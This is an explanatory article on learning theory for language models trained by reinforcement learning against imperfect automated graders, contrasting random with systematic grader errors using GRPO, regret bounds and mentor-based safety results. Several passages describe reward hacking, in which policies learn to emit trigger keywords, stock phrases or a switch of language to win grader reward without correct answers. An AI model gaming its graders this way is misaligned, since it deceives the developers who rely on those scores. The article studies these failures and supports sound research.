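# Learning guarantees when an automated grader makes systematic errors

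## Graders, training and kinds of error

Developers increasingly train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics, programming and a growing range of other work, a program or a second model scores the attempts. A grader, also called a verifier or a judge in research papers, is any automatic procedure that scores a model's output during training.

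Learning theory has guarantees for learners whose labels or advisors are sometimes wrong. Whether those guarantees cover a model trained against a faulty grader depends on what kind of mistakes the grader makes and how training affects those mistakes.

The true reward is the score the designers intend, which usually cannot be observed during training. The grader reward is the score the grader gives, which training maximises. In the simplest case, both are 0 or 1. A false positive is then a wrong output that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that it rejects. What counts as wrong depends on what the designers want. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader error, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that a right answer reached by faulty steps is a false positive if the designers wanted valid reasoning, but is not an error if they only wanted the answer.

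### The training loop

The policy is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over outputs for each question. The base policy is the model before training against the grader begins. At each step, the training program draws a batch of questions, samples several outputs from the policy for each question, sends them to the grader and adjusts the policy according to the scores.

A widely used rule for the adjustment is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The method it replaced trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict how well the policy will do, so that the program can tell whether a score beats expectations. GRPO does without that network and compares each output with the others for the same question. If output i has grader reward rᵢ, its advantage is

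Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where m is the mean and s the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The update makes the text of outputs with a positive advantage more probable and the text of outputs with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A cap on the size of each change, and often a penalty for drifting from a reference model, keep single steps small.

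Suppose the policy gives eight answers to a question and the grader accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected answer −0.58. If the grader accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that practitioners often sample far more answers per question than with older methods, because the signal comes entirely from comparing answers to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question.

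The formula does not include correctness. If one of the two accepted answers is wrong, it also gets +1.73, and the update strengthens it as much as the right one. Gupta and Joshi conclude more generally that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives.

### Four common graders and how often they err

An answer checker extracts the final answer from an output and compares it with a reference answer, using string rules, numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra. Its most common error is rejecting a correct answer written in an unexpected form. In mathematics, Gupta and Joshi report, such checkers accept on average 86 to 93% of correct answers (their recall), and at least 99% of what they accept is correct (their precision). The lower recall figure comes from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which tested three popular checkers on questions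 from four mathematical datasets. It took the verdicts of another model, GPT-4o, as the truth, after confirming on 1,000 examples that they agreed closely with those of human annotators. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical failure, in which the checker rejected 0.028672 because the reference answer was written as 448/15625, the same number. The share of correct answers accepted also depends heavily on a checker's settings. In one audit that the survey covers, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers.

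Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its results with the expected ones. They tend to make the opposite error, accepting a wrong program because no test triggers its fault. The survey gives a figure of 15.30% for the original tests of MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), the source of that figure, compares those tests, about three per exercise, with a later set of about a hundred per exercise. The survey describes the figure as a share of the programs that the later tests reject, but Zhang measures leakiness as the share of programs passing the original tests that fail the later ones. The 15.30% is therefore best read as a share of accepted programs, not as a false-positive rate. The later tests also have faults. Zhang examined 2,821 programs that had earned reward in training but failed the later tests, and found that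 only 47.57% were definitely wrong.

A reward model is a neural network that developers train to score outputs, typically from examples of better and worse ones. The survey's example is AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, which accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The test's wrong answers were artificial corruptions, so the 2.0% rate may differ for mistakes that a model makes on its own.

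A language-model judge is a general or specialised model that reads the output and returns a verdict. Gupta and Joshi report 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives for one judge on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. These numbers also come from Cai and colleagues, who describe one of the false positives. Asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50, the model being graded misquoted the question and printed a row of empty answer boxes, and the judge accepted this as correct.

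Graders of the same type don't always err in the same direction. AceMath-7B-RM, for example, is an exception to the pattern for its type because it errs mostly by rejecting correct answers. According to the survey, the direction depends on what the grader checks and who built it. Tests written by people tend to accept wrong programs, for instance, while in one study 61.9% of the repair tests that a language model wrote were defective and rejected the reference solution.

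### J, random error and systematic error

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Youden's index, J, combines them:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate = 1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate

J measures how much more often the grader accepts a correct output than a wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and negative for one that accepts wrong outputs more often than correct ones. For AceMath-7B-RM, J is 1 − 0.392 − 0.020, or 0.59. When errors are random, J determines the speed and direction of learning.

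Subtracting the MATH-500 judge's two error percentages from 1 gives 0.50, but this is not J, because both are percentages of all 500 answers. Cai and colleagues counted 168 false positives and 81 false negatives. To calculate J, the first count must be divided by the number of wrong answers and the second by the number of correct answers. If W of the 500 answers were wrong, then J = 1 − 168/W − 81/(500 − W). This is at most 0.035, when W is about 295, so at best the judge was barely more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. If W was below about 247 or above about 340, J was negative, and the judge accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

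Two graders with the same J can still behave very differently in training, because J does not record which outputs the errors fall on. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, draw the distinction that matters most here. An error is random if its chance depends only on whether the output is correct, and on nothing else about the question or the output. It is systematic if it depends on some property of the question or output, so that it recurs whenever the property does. Their experiments use sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answer is 79.637, and add deliberate faults to an otherwise exact grader. Applied to that sum, the faults look like this:

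| Output | True reward | Fault in the grader | Grader reward | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.637 | 1 | Rejects a fifth of correct answers by lot | 0, one time in five | Random false negative |
| 81.637 | 0 | Accepts a fifth of wrong answers by lot | 1, one time in five | Random false positive |
| 79.637, set as a displayed formula | 1 | Rejects any output with display-formula markup | 0 | Systematic false negative |
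| 80 | 0 | Accepts anything within 10% of the answer | 1 | Systematic false positive |
| −33.054, with "python" in the working | 0 | Accepts any output containing "python" | 1 | Systematic false positive |

A systematic error can be rare. If the policy hardly ever writes "python", the last grader in the table has a very low false-positive rate and a J close to 1. But the error becomes exploitable if the policy produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

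Much of the error in real graders looks systematic. Answer checkers misjudge answers written in particular notations and formats. As Zhang stresses, a weak set of unit tests accepts the same wrong program every time it appears, whereas random error varies independently between attempts and tends to average out. Theoretical work has mostly studied random error because it is tractable. Cai and colleagues assume error rates that do not vary with the question or the output, and they acknowledge that real graders can violate this assumption, for example when a stock phrase makes acceptance more likely.

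### What a learning guarantee is

A learning guarantee is a mathematical statement that, under stated assumptions, a learner's error or regret will stay below some bound with a stated probability.

A simple example concerns measuring a grader. Suppose a developer draws n outputs at random and obtains trusted labels for them, meaning judgments from a source that everyone takes to be correct. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, implies that with probability at least 1 − δ the grader's error rate in the sample lies within

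√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of its error rate on the whole population of outputs. With 1,000 outputs and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. The result needs no assumption about why the grader errs, and systematic errors do it no harm. It does need the outputs to be independent draws from the population that the developer cares about. If the developer measures the grader on last month's outputs and then uses it on this month's, the inequality no longer applies, however large the sample was.

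An advisor is any fallible source of recommended actions, labels or evaluations that a learner consults, and a grader is an advisor that supplies evaluations. Regret is how much less reward a learner gets than a stated comparator, such as the best policy in some class or the best of several advisors. If the best advisor would have got 82 questions out of 100 right and the learner got 70, the learner's regret is 12. Many theorems show that regret over T rounds is at most a constant multiple of √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

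The usefulness of such a bound depends on its comparator and its measure of reward. A learner with low regret against a poor advisor may still do badly. A bound on regret in grader reward also guarantees nothing, by itself, about true reward. For example, under the last grader in the table, a policy that writes "python" in every output has no regret in grader reward, even if it never gets a sum right.

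### Why a grader differs from a fixed set of noisy labels

In the textbook problem of noisy labels, someone labels a set of examples, gets some of them wrong, and gives the set to a learner. If 5% of the labels are wrong at the start, 5% stay wrong whatever the learner does.

Let e(x, y) be the probability that the grader errs on output y to question x. The false-positive rate in training is the average of e over the wrong outputs that the current policy produces. If errors are random, e is the same for every wrong output, so the rate does not depend on the policy. If errors are systematic, e varies between outputs, so the rate depends on how often the policy produces each wrong output. For example, if 2% of wrong outputs contain "python", the keyword grader has a false-positive rate of 2%. If training raises that share to 50%, the false-positive rate also rises to 50%, even though the grader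 is unchanged.

The error figures for the four types of grader all describe fixed sets of outputs, and there are signs that they do not hold for other outputs. Huang and colleagues found that answer checkers rejected more correct answers when the answers came from stronger models. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong outputs from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. Both comparisons are between different models, not between stages of one model's training. For graders with a reference answer, the survey treats it as a hypothesis that the pattern also holds during training.

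Training can change a grader's error rate, but it does not always do so. Egashira and colleagues built a grader that rejected every answer in English. Its false-negative rate began near 100% and fell quickly as the models changed how they wrote, one of them by switching to Chinese. In Zhang's experiment with leaky unit tests, the share of rewarded programs that failed the later tests barely changed over 400 steps, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last.

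*DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, warned that an old reward model may not be good enough to supervise the current policy, and tried retraining it on the policy's newer outputs. Retraining is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy will learn correctly. Theorems about imperfect labels and advisors do provide guarantees, but they often assume that the frequency or location of errors is fixed in advance. In training, the grader's scores change the policy, and the policy changes which errors the grader makes, so the question is which guarantees still hold.

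## What guarantees for imperfect advisors assume

Four well-studied problems closely resemble training a model against a faulty grader. In these problems, a learner gets predictions, labels or actions from advisors that are sometimes wrong, and each has a theorem about how well the learner can still do.

### Choosing among experts

*A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) starts with a gambler who keeps losing on horses and decides to split each race's stake among his friends. He wants to end up nearly as well off as if he had bet everything with the luckiest of them. The general problem has N experts and T rounds. In each round the learner divides its weight among the experts, sees a loss between 0 and 1 for each, and suffers the weighted average of those losses. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best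 single expert.

Always following the expert with the lowest total loss so far can fail badly. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two experts. One has losses ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the other has 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. From the second round on, the leader is always the expert about to lose, so the learner loses almost every round while each expert loses only half of them.

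Freund and Schapire's algorithm, Hedge, keeps some weight on everyone. After an expert has a loss ℓ, Hedge multiplies that expert's weight by e^(−λℓ), where λ is the learning rate. De Rooij and colleagues derive the standard bound:

regret ≤ (ln N)/λ + λT/8

The first term is the price of starting without knowing which expert is best, and the second is the price of reacting to every loss. Setting λ = √(8 ln N / T) makes them equal and gives

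regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

With 10,000 rounds and 10 experts, λ is 0.043, so an expert that loses a full point keeps about 96% of its weight. The regret is at most 107, or 0.011 per round. This matches a known lower bound for the worst case, so there is little room for a better algorithm. (The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a simpler analysis whose bound is twice as large.)

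The theorem assumes little about the experts, who can be unreliable or even all wrong at once. Freund and Schapire even let an adversary choose the losses after seeing how the learner has divided its weight. The learning rate λ must be chosen with care, because if it stays fixed while T grows, the second term of the bound grows in proportion to T. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, 2020) studies a forecaster with one honest expert and one malicious one. It shows that the classical algorithm cannot resist the malicious expert, whereas an adaptive version is asymptotically optimal.

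However, these guarantees assume that the learner sees its true losses. The gambler always learns which horse won, even if he misjudged which friends to trust.

### Labels with random and malicious errors

In the noisy-label problem, the learner usually aims to find a rule that, with high probability, errs on at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same distribution. In 1988 Angluin and Laird introduced a simple model of the noise. A sampling procedure produces a correctly labelled example, and a noise process may then corrupt its label, independently of the other examples. If the process flips each label with probability η, the learner can succeed for any η below one half, but the number of examples it needs grows as 1/(1 − 2η)².

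The reason is a short calculation. Suppose a rule is truly wrong on a fraction d of examples. It disagrees with a noisy label either when the rule is right and the noise flipped the label, or when the rule is wrong and the noise left the label alone. The rate of disagreement is therefore

(1 − d)η + d(1 − η) = η + (1 − 2η)d

The correct rule has d = 0, so it disagrees least with the noisy labels. Noise doesn't change which rule fits best, but it shrinks the differences between rules by a factor of 1 − 2η. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a difference k times smaller takes k² times as many examples. Flipping 10% of labels multiplies the number of examples needed by 1.6, flipping 40% by 25, and flipping 45% by 100. If a grader's false-positive and false-negative rates both equal η, then J = 1 − 2η.

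Errors that an adversary chooses are far more damaging. In the malicious model, each example has probability β of coming from an adversary who can supply any input with any label. No algorithm can guarantee an error below ε once β reaches ε/(1 + ε), which is 4.8% for a 5% error target.

To see why, imagine two candidate rules that differ on only one input, which makes up a fraction ε of honest examples. To get its error below ε, the learner must label that input correctly. Honest examples of it make up (1 − β)ε of the data. The adversary uses its whole share β on the same input, with the wrong label. When β = (1 − β)ε, or β = ε/(1 + ε), right and wrong labels for that input are equally common. The data then look the same whichever rule is true, so collecting more doesn't help.

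A learner with a target error rate of 5% can tolerate having 49% of its labels flipped at random if it has about 2,500 times the usual amount of data, but it can't tolerate an adversary who controls 5% of its examples. The adversary's advantage comes from putting all its errors in one place. A grader's systematic errors are also concentrated, even though nobody chooses them to mislead the learner.

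### An advisor that never enters a trap

With experts, a mistake adds at most one round's loss, but in other settings a single mistake can do permanent harm. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example in which a learner receives a reward of 1 per step while it takes action a, but taking action b even once puts it permanently in a state with reward 0, which the paper calls a trap. In a second environment, the two actions swap roles. A learner that doesn't know which environment it is in has no safe way to find out, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of them. Most earlier guarantees for reinforcement learning assume that there are no traps, or that the learner starts afresh after each episode.

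Kosoy's solution is to let the learner hand any step to an advisor, who acts in its place while it watches. The environment has finitely many states, and the next state depends only on the current state and action, apart from chance. The learner begins with a list of N hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. The advisor must be "ε-sane", which means that in every state it meets two conditions:

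- It never takes an action that lowers the best long-run value still attainable. Every step into a trap has probability zero.
- It takes a long-term optimal action with probability greater than ε.

Long-run value here means the best achievable discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, in the limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. An action is long-term optimal if it is best for every γ close enough to 1.

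The second condition is easy to meet. If no action leads to a trap, an advisor who picks among ten actions at random is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1. The first condition allows no violations, even rare ones.

The algorithm uses the first condition directly. At intervals, the learner draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, the learner checks every hypothesis it has not discarded, and it delegates the step if the advisor would never take that action under one of them. If an action passes this check, the advisor sometimes takes it under every remaining hypothesis, so the action is safe under the true hypothesis, provided the learner has not discarded that hypothesis. Delegated steps are also informative, because the advisor's behavior differs between the hypotheses.

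Kosoy proves that regret, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of delegations grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Here 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the learner plans. If this horizon rises from 10,000 to 100 million steps, the bound on regret falls to a tenth and the number of delegations rises about tenfold. But the constants are large. With N hypotheses, the regret bound contains a factor of N^(3/2), which is about 32 for N = 10. Even if every other constant were 1, the bound would then exceed 1, the maximum possible regret, for horizons shorter than a million steps.

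Within those limits, the learner can end up far better than its advisor, even one that mostly acts at random, because the learner also observes the true reward.

Readers of Kosoy's work have objected that assuming a sane advisor assumes away a large part of the original problem. To avoid every catastrophic action, an advisor would have to understand the situations that an AI creates, including much of the AI's reasoning. Kosoy agreed that this was a real difficulty, since a person who acts sanely alone might not do so when taking over halfway through a plan whose reasons are hidden. She proposed that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning, which would count as part of the environment. A learner that takes only actions the advisor might take would then have to keep the diary too, and the advisor could read it on taking over. One critic raised the case of an AI building a nuclear reactor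 that its advisor doesn't understand. Kosoy replied that a sane advisor would not build a reactor without first seeing an explanation, so the learner would not either.

This reply is an informal sketch, and it depends on the advisor's ability to judge explanations. An advisor who accepts a persuasive but wrong explanation is not sane in Kosoy's sense. Her earlier post *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* uses a local version of the condition, which applies only while the advisor and the reward signal are still reliable. The post describes this version as "still unrealistic for humans in the real world", because it assumes an advisor who can already avoid any catastrophe.

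Kosoy later weakened the premise. *New paper* (2019), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Kosoy was a research associate, mentions a variant in which the learner can avert catastrophes that its advisor could not avert alone. The advisor may lose a little long-term value while a catastrophe threatens, but must still be sane once the danger has passed.

### Asking a mentor for help

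*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not require the list of hypotheses or the observed reward. At each step the learner sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. An action's payoff, which the learner never sees, is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving the whole run. The learner's regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus its own.

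To learn anything about new inputs, the learner must be able to transfer what the mentor showed it on old ones. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that using the mentor's action for input x′ on a different input x changes the payoff by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′. They prove that with this assumption alone, if the learner asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections and lets the right action vary freely from one to the next, so a learner that rarely asks must guess in most of them.

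The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is fatal. The algorithm runs a version of Hedge over the policies in the class, updating it only on some of the steps where it asks the mentor. It also asks whenever Hedge proposes an action that it has never seen the mentor take on a nearby input. Hedge limits how often the algorithm departs from the mentor's policy, and the distance check limits how much harm each departure can do. As T grows, both the total regret and the share of steps on which the algorithm asks go to zero.

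A sequel, by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extends the result to environments where actions permanently affect later states and the learner must earn reward as well as survive. Regret is now the difference in total reward when mentor and learner start from the same state. Leaving out constants and logarithms, both the regret and the number of queries grow as

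T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. This is slower than T, so regret per step and the query rate both vanish, but the number of dimensions matters a great deal. Over a million steps, the formula gives about 32,000 queries for n = 1 and 534,000 for n = 10. For n = 1,000 the learner would ask on more than 99% of steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the rate is barely below linear when n is large, and that their algorithm needs a perfect measure of the distance between states.

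In both papers the learner is only as good as its mentor. If a mentor avoids catastrophe with probability 0.9999 at each step, it survives 100,000 steps with a probability of about 0.00005, and a learner with no regret does no better. The 2024 paper argues that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists it may be better not to go ahead. Kosoy's learner can surpass a poor advisor, but it must observe the reward and have the true environment on its list of possible environments. Plaut's learner needs neither, but it reproduces the mentor's faults.

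### The regret identity

The effect of a faulty grader on a regret bound is easy to derive. Suppose the learner divides its weight among N behaviours, such as different ways of answering a question. In round t, behaviour i has true reward rₜ(i) and grader reward gₜ(i). Its inflation is the difference:

bₜ(i) = gₜ(i) − rₜ(i)

Inflation is positive where the grader is too generous and negative where it is too harsh. Let pₜ(i) be the learner's weight on behaviour i, and let c be the comparator, for example the behaviour with the highest true reward. The true regret per round is

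(1/T) Σₜ [ rₜ(c) − Σᵢ pₜ(i) rₜ(i) ]

Replacing each r by g − b and collecting terms gives

(1/T) Σₜ [ gₜ(c) − Σᵢ pₜ(i) gₜ(i) ] + (1/T) Σₜ [ Σᵢ pₜ(i) bₜ(i) − bₜ(c) ]

or, in words:

**true regret = regret in grader reward + (average inflation on the learned policy − average inflation on the comparator)**

The identity holds for any grader and any learner. Hedge's theorem bounds the regret in grader reward but not the part in brackets, which depends on how the grader's errors are distributed over behaviours.

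Only the difference in average inflation between the learned policy and the comparator matters. A grader that adds 0.05 to every score does no harm, because the two averages cancel. Underscoring the comparator does as much damage as overscoring the learned policy, so an answer checker that rejects the notation used by the best behaviour can mislead training even if it never accepts a wrong answer. When errors are random, inflation depends only on how often a behaviour is correct, and the identity takes a simpler form.

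Now suppose the grader is exact for nine of ten behaviours and adds 0.05 to the remaining one:

| Behaviour | True reward | Inflation | Grader reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Eight others | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Over 10,000 rounds, Hedge's regret in grader reward is at most 0.011 per round, and by the end B has about 73 times the weight of A. As the policy settles on B, the difference in inflation approaches 0.05, nearly five times that bound. Regret against A then approaches −0.01 in grader reward, because B scores higher, and −0.01 + 0.05 = 0.04 in true reward.

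Longer training makes this worse. With a million rounds, Hedge's bound falls to 0.0011 per round, but the average true regret gets closer to 0.04 because the learner chooses B in a larger share of rounds. The learner cannot detect the error because it receives only the scores, which would be the same if B really deserved 0.71.

Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, use an inequality of the same kind. They study experts whose losses come from a fixed distribution while an adversary alters what the learner sees, as when malicious users distort the feedback to a recommendation system. If C is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change to any expert's loss in that round, total regret in true losses exceeds total regret in observed losses by at most 2C. The factor of 2 covers the case where the adversary lowers the observed loss of the learner's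 choice and raises that of the comparator at the same time.

Amir and colleagues prove that a version of Hedge with a decreasing learning rate has total regret of order (ln N)/Δ + C, where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best experts. For fixed C, this does not grow with T. No learner can avoid the dependence on C. When one of two experts is perfect and the other is always wrong, the adversary can show zero loss for both during the first C rounds, so the learner must guess and loses C/2 on average.

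This guarantee is reassuring about a burst of bad feedback, but much less so about a grader with a systematic error. In the example with A and B, C is 0.05 × 10,000 = 500, and it doubles if training runs twice as long. The theorem still holds, but it no longer guarantees that regret per round shrinks.

*On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) gives a better bound, in which the regret added by corruption grows only with the square root of C. This bound applies to regret measured on the corrupted losses. Ito explains that this measure is appropriate if the corruption changes the experts' own predictions, since the learner then suffers the altered losses. If the corruption changes only what the learner observes, regret should be measured on the original losses. A faulty grader changes an output's score but not the output itself, so the better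 bound covers only the grader-reward part of the identity.

### Premises that a grader can break

**Errors independent of the learner.** The analysis of noisy labels assumes that every label has the same probability of being flipped. Suppose instead that a grader mislabels exactly the examples containing a certain keyword, which are 2% of the total. A rule that copies the grader's mistake matches every label, so it fits better than the correct rule, which disagrees with 2% of them. More data only strengthens the evidence for the wrong rule. When a policy is trained against this grader, the error rate can rise above 2%, because the policy can learn to produce the keyword more often.

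Hedge can handle errors that depend on the learner, because it allows adversarial losses, but it must be given the true losses. A developer who has ten graders and wants to rely on the best could run Hedge with the graders as experts only by supplying a loss for each grader in each round, which requires knowing which verdicts were right. Scoring each grader by its agreement with the others would reward conformity, even when the graders share a mistake.

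Kosoy's two conditions on an advisor translate roughly into error rates for a grader, if accepting an output counts as taking an action. A sane grader never accepts an output that does irreversible harm, and it accepts the best output with a probability of at least ε. It may still reject good outputs often. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM errs in the right direction, toward rejecting correct answers, but it has a false-positive rate of 2.0%. These false positives hardly matter for math problems, where a wrong answer does no irreversible harm, but they matter for an agent that can delete files or send payments during training.

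The noisy-label guarantee assumes a fixed input distribution, so it covers only new examples from the same source as the old ones. But the outputs that a grader scores shift as the policy changes. Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that such shifts are inevitable in general settings, and that no reward function fixed in advance can deal with the uncertainty they create. The mentor algorithms respond to unfamiliar inputs by asking a mentor who knows what to do. An ordinary grader scores unfamiliar outputs just as it does familiar ones, and the policy update uses both scores in the same way.

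## When grader errors are random

In the earlier example, Hedge went wrong because the grader added 0.05 to behaviour B's score and nothing to behaviour A's. A grader with random errors can't favour one behaviour like this, because its chance of a mistake depends only on whether the output is correct. Training against it therefore still has the right objective, which is the strongest argument that an imperfect grader is good enough.

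### Why the ranking of policies survives

Write FPR and FNR for the false-positive and false-negative rates. If a fraction R of a policy's outputs are correct, its average grader reward is

R(1 − FNR) + (1 − R)FPR = **FPR + J × R**

Expected grader reward is therefore a straight-line function of true reward, with slope J. When J is positive, policies rank the same by either reward, so the policy with the highest expected grader reward also has the highest true reward. For example, if FPR is 10% and FNR is 20%, J is 0.7. Behaviours A and B, with true rewards of 0.70 and 0.66, then have average grader rewards of 0.59 and 0.562. A still leads, but by 0.028 instead of 0.04.

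The regret identity also becomes simpler. A policy's inflation is now FPR − (1 − J)R, so the difference in inflation between the learned policy and the comparator is (1 − J) times the true regret. Putting this into the identity and solving gives

**true regret = regret in grader reward / J**

Dividing a bound on regret in grader reward by J gives a bound on expected true regret. With J = 0.7, Hedge's bound of 0.011 per round for 10 experts and 10,000 rounds becomes 0.015. Because the bound per round shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, training for 1/J² (about two) times as many rounds brings it back to 0.011. The same factor of 1/J² appeared in the theory of noisy labels.

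### How J sets the speed and direction of learning

The equation for average reward doesn't show how fast a policy improves under GRPO, which rescales the rewards within each group. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work this out by following w, the share of a policy's answers to a question that are wrong. The grader accepts a share q of all answers, where

q = (1 − w)(1 − FNR) + w × FPR

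and the standard deviation of its rewards is σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, a correct answer has an average advantage of Jw/σ and a wrong one has −J(1 − w)/σ. The difference between them, the advantage gap, is

**J/σ**

If the same grader scores 100 answers to a question that the policy gets right 20% of the time, it accepts 16 of the 20 correct answers and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so q is 0.24 and σ is 0.43. A third of the accepted answers are wrong, and each of these gets an advantage of +1.78, the same as an accepted correct answer. But the 72 wrong answers that the grader rejects get −0.56 each. On average, a correct answer gets +1.31 and a wrong one −0.33, a gap of 1.64. With a perfect grader, σ would be 0.40 and the gap 2.5. The errors therefore make the average push toward correct answers about a third weaker without changing its direction.

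Rad and colleagues then derive how the share of wrong answers changes over time:

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²

Here η is the learning rate. One factor of w(1 − w) reflects the need for both correct and wrong answers, since without both there is nothing to compare. The other appears because a given change in the model's internal scores moves a probability most when it is near one half. Everything after the minus sign is positive except possibly J, so there are three regimes:

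- If J is above zero, the share of wrong answers falls toward zero.
- If J is zero, there is no systematic change, and the policy only drifts by chance.
- If J is below zero, the share of wrong answers rises toward one.

Rad and colleagues call the change at J = 0 a phase transition. Above it, they argue, noise affects how fast the learner learns but not where it ends up, and a grader with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. This result applies to an idealised learner that takes small steps and is not penalised for leaving the base policy. The learner must also get the question right occasionally, because if w starts at exactly 1 it stays there.

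The analysis extends to questions with several wrong answers. Random errors don't favour any particular wrong answer, so training reduces the most common ones fastest, and the remaining wrong answers become more evenly distributed. No single wrong answer can come to dominate while J is positive.

### A test on programming problems

To test these predictions, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the unit tests' verdicts as correct and flipped them at random at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, with eight answers per question and no penalty for moving away from the base policy. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

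| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The experiment clearly shows the change of direction at J = 0, but it gives much less support to the claim that noise leaves the final accuracy unchanged. This is because the runs stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisier ones were still behind. Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about where the curves would end.

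The collapse at J = −0.1 was also faster than expected from the equation. The advantage gap at the starting accuracy was only about −0.2 in that run. The run with J = 0.3 and no false negatives had a much larger gap, about +0.7, but gained less than two points. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer answers that hit the length limit and scored zero, which would add false negatives and lower J further.

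The two rows with J = 0.3 differ by 1.4 points. Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives at equal J, as do Gupta and Joshi. The formula for the advantage gap suggests that this depends on how hard the questions are. If the policy is right 12.8% of the time, the grader with only false negatives accepts about 4% of answers, so σ is 0.19 and the gap is 1.56. The grader with only false positives accepts 74%, so σ is 0.44 and the gap is 0.68. Groups of eight narrow this difference, because about 73% of the first grader's groups would contain no accepted answer and provide no training signal, but the first grader still has the larger gap.

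Above 50% accuracy, the formula reverses the order, making false negatives more harmful than false positives. Rad and colleagues' own analysis of late training agrees. When few wrong answers remain, their share falls in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives but only to 1/t with them. Rad and colleagues cite these rates in support of their experimental result, although the rates imply that false negatives are the more harmful error. False positives therefore seem more harmful on questions that the policy usually gets wrong, but the experiment doesn't establish which error is more harmful on easier ones.

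### Flipping the rewards of whole questions

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found a more striking tolerance for noise. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the rewards for a random share of the questions, so that every correct answer to those questions earned 0 and every wrong answer earned 1. With 40% of questions reversed, J is only 0.2, yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. With 50% reversed, J is zero, and training failed.

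The noisy rewards may not explain all of this improvement. In another experiment in the same paper, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for using phrases such as "First I need to" and never checked its answers. Accuracy still peaked at 70.2%, then fell as the model reasoned for so long that it ran out of space. They conclude that the model had already learned to reason before reinforcement learning, which mainly brought out useful habits.

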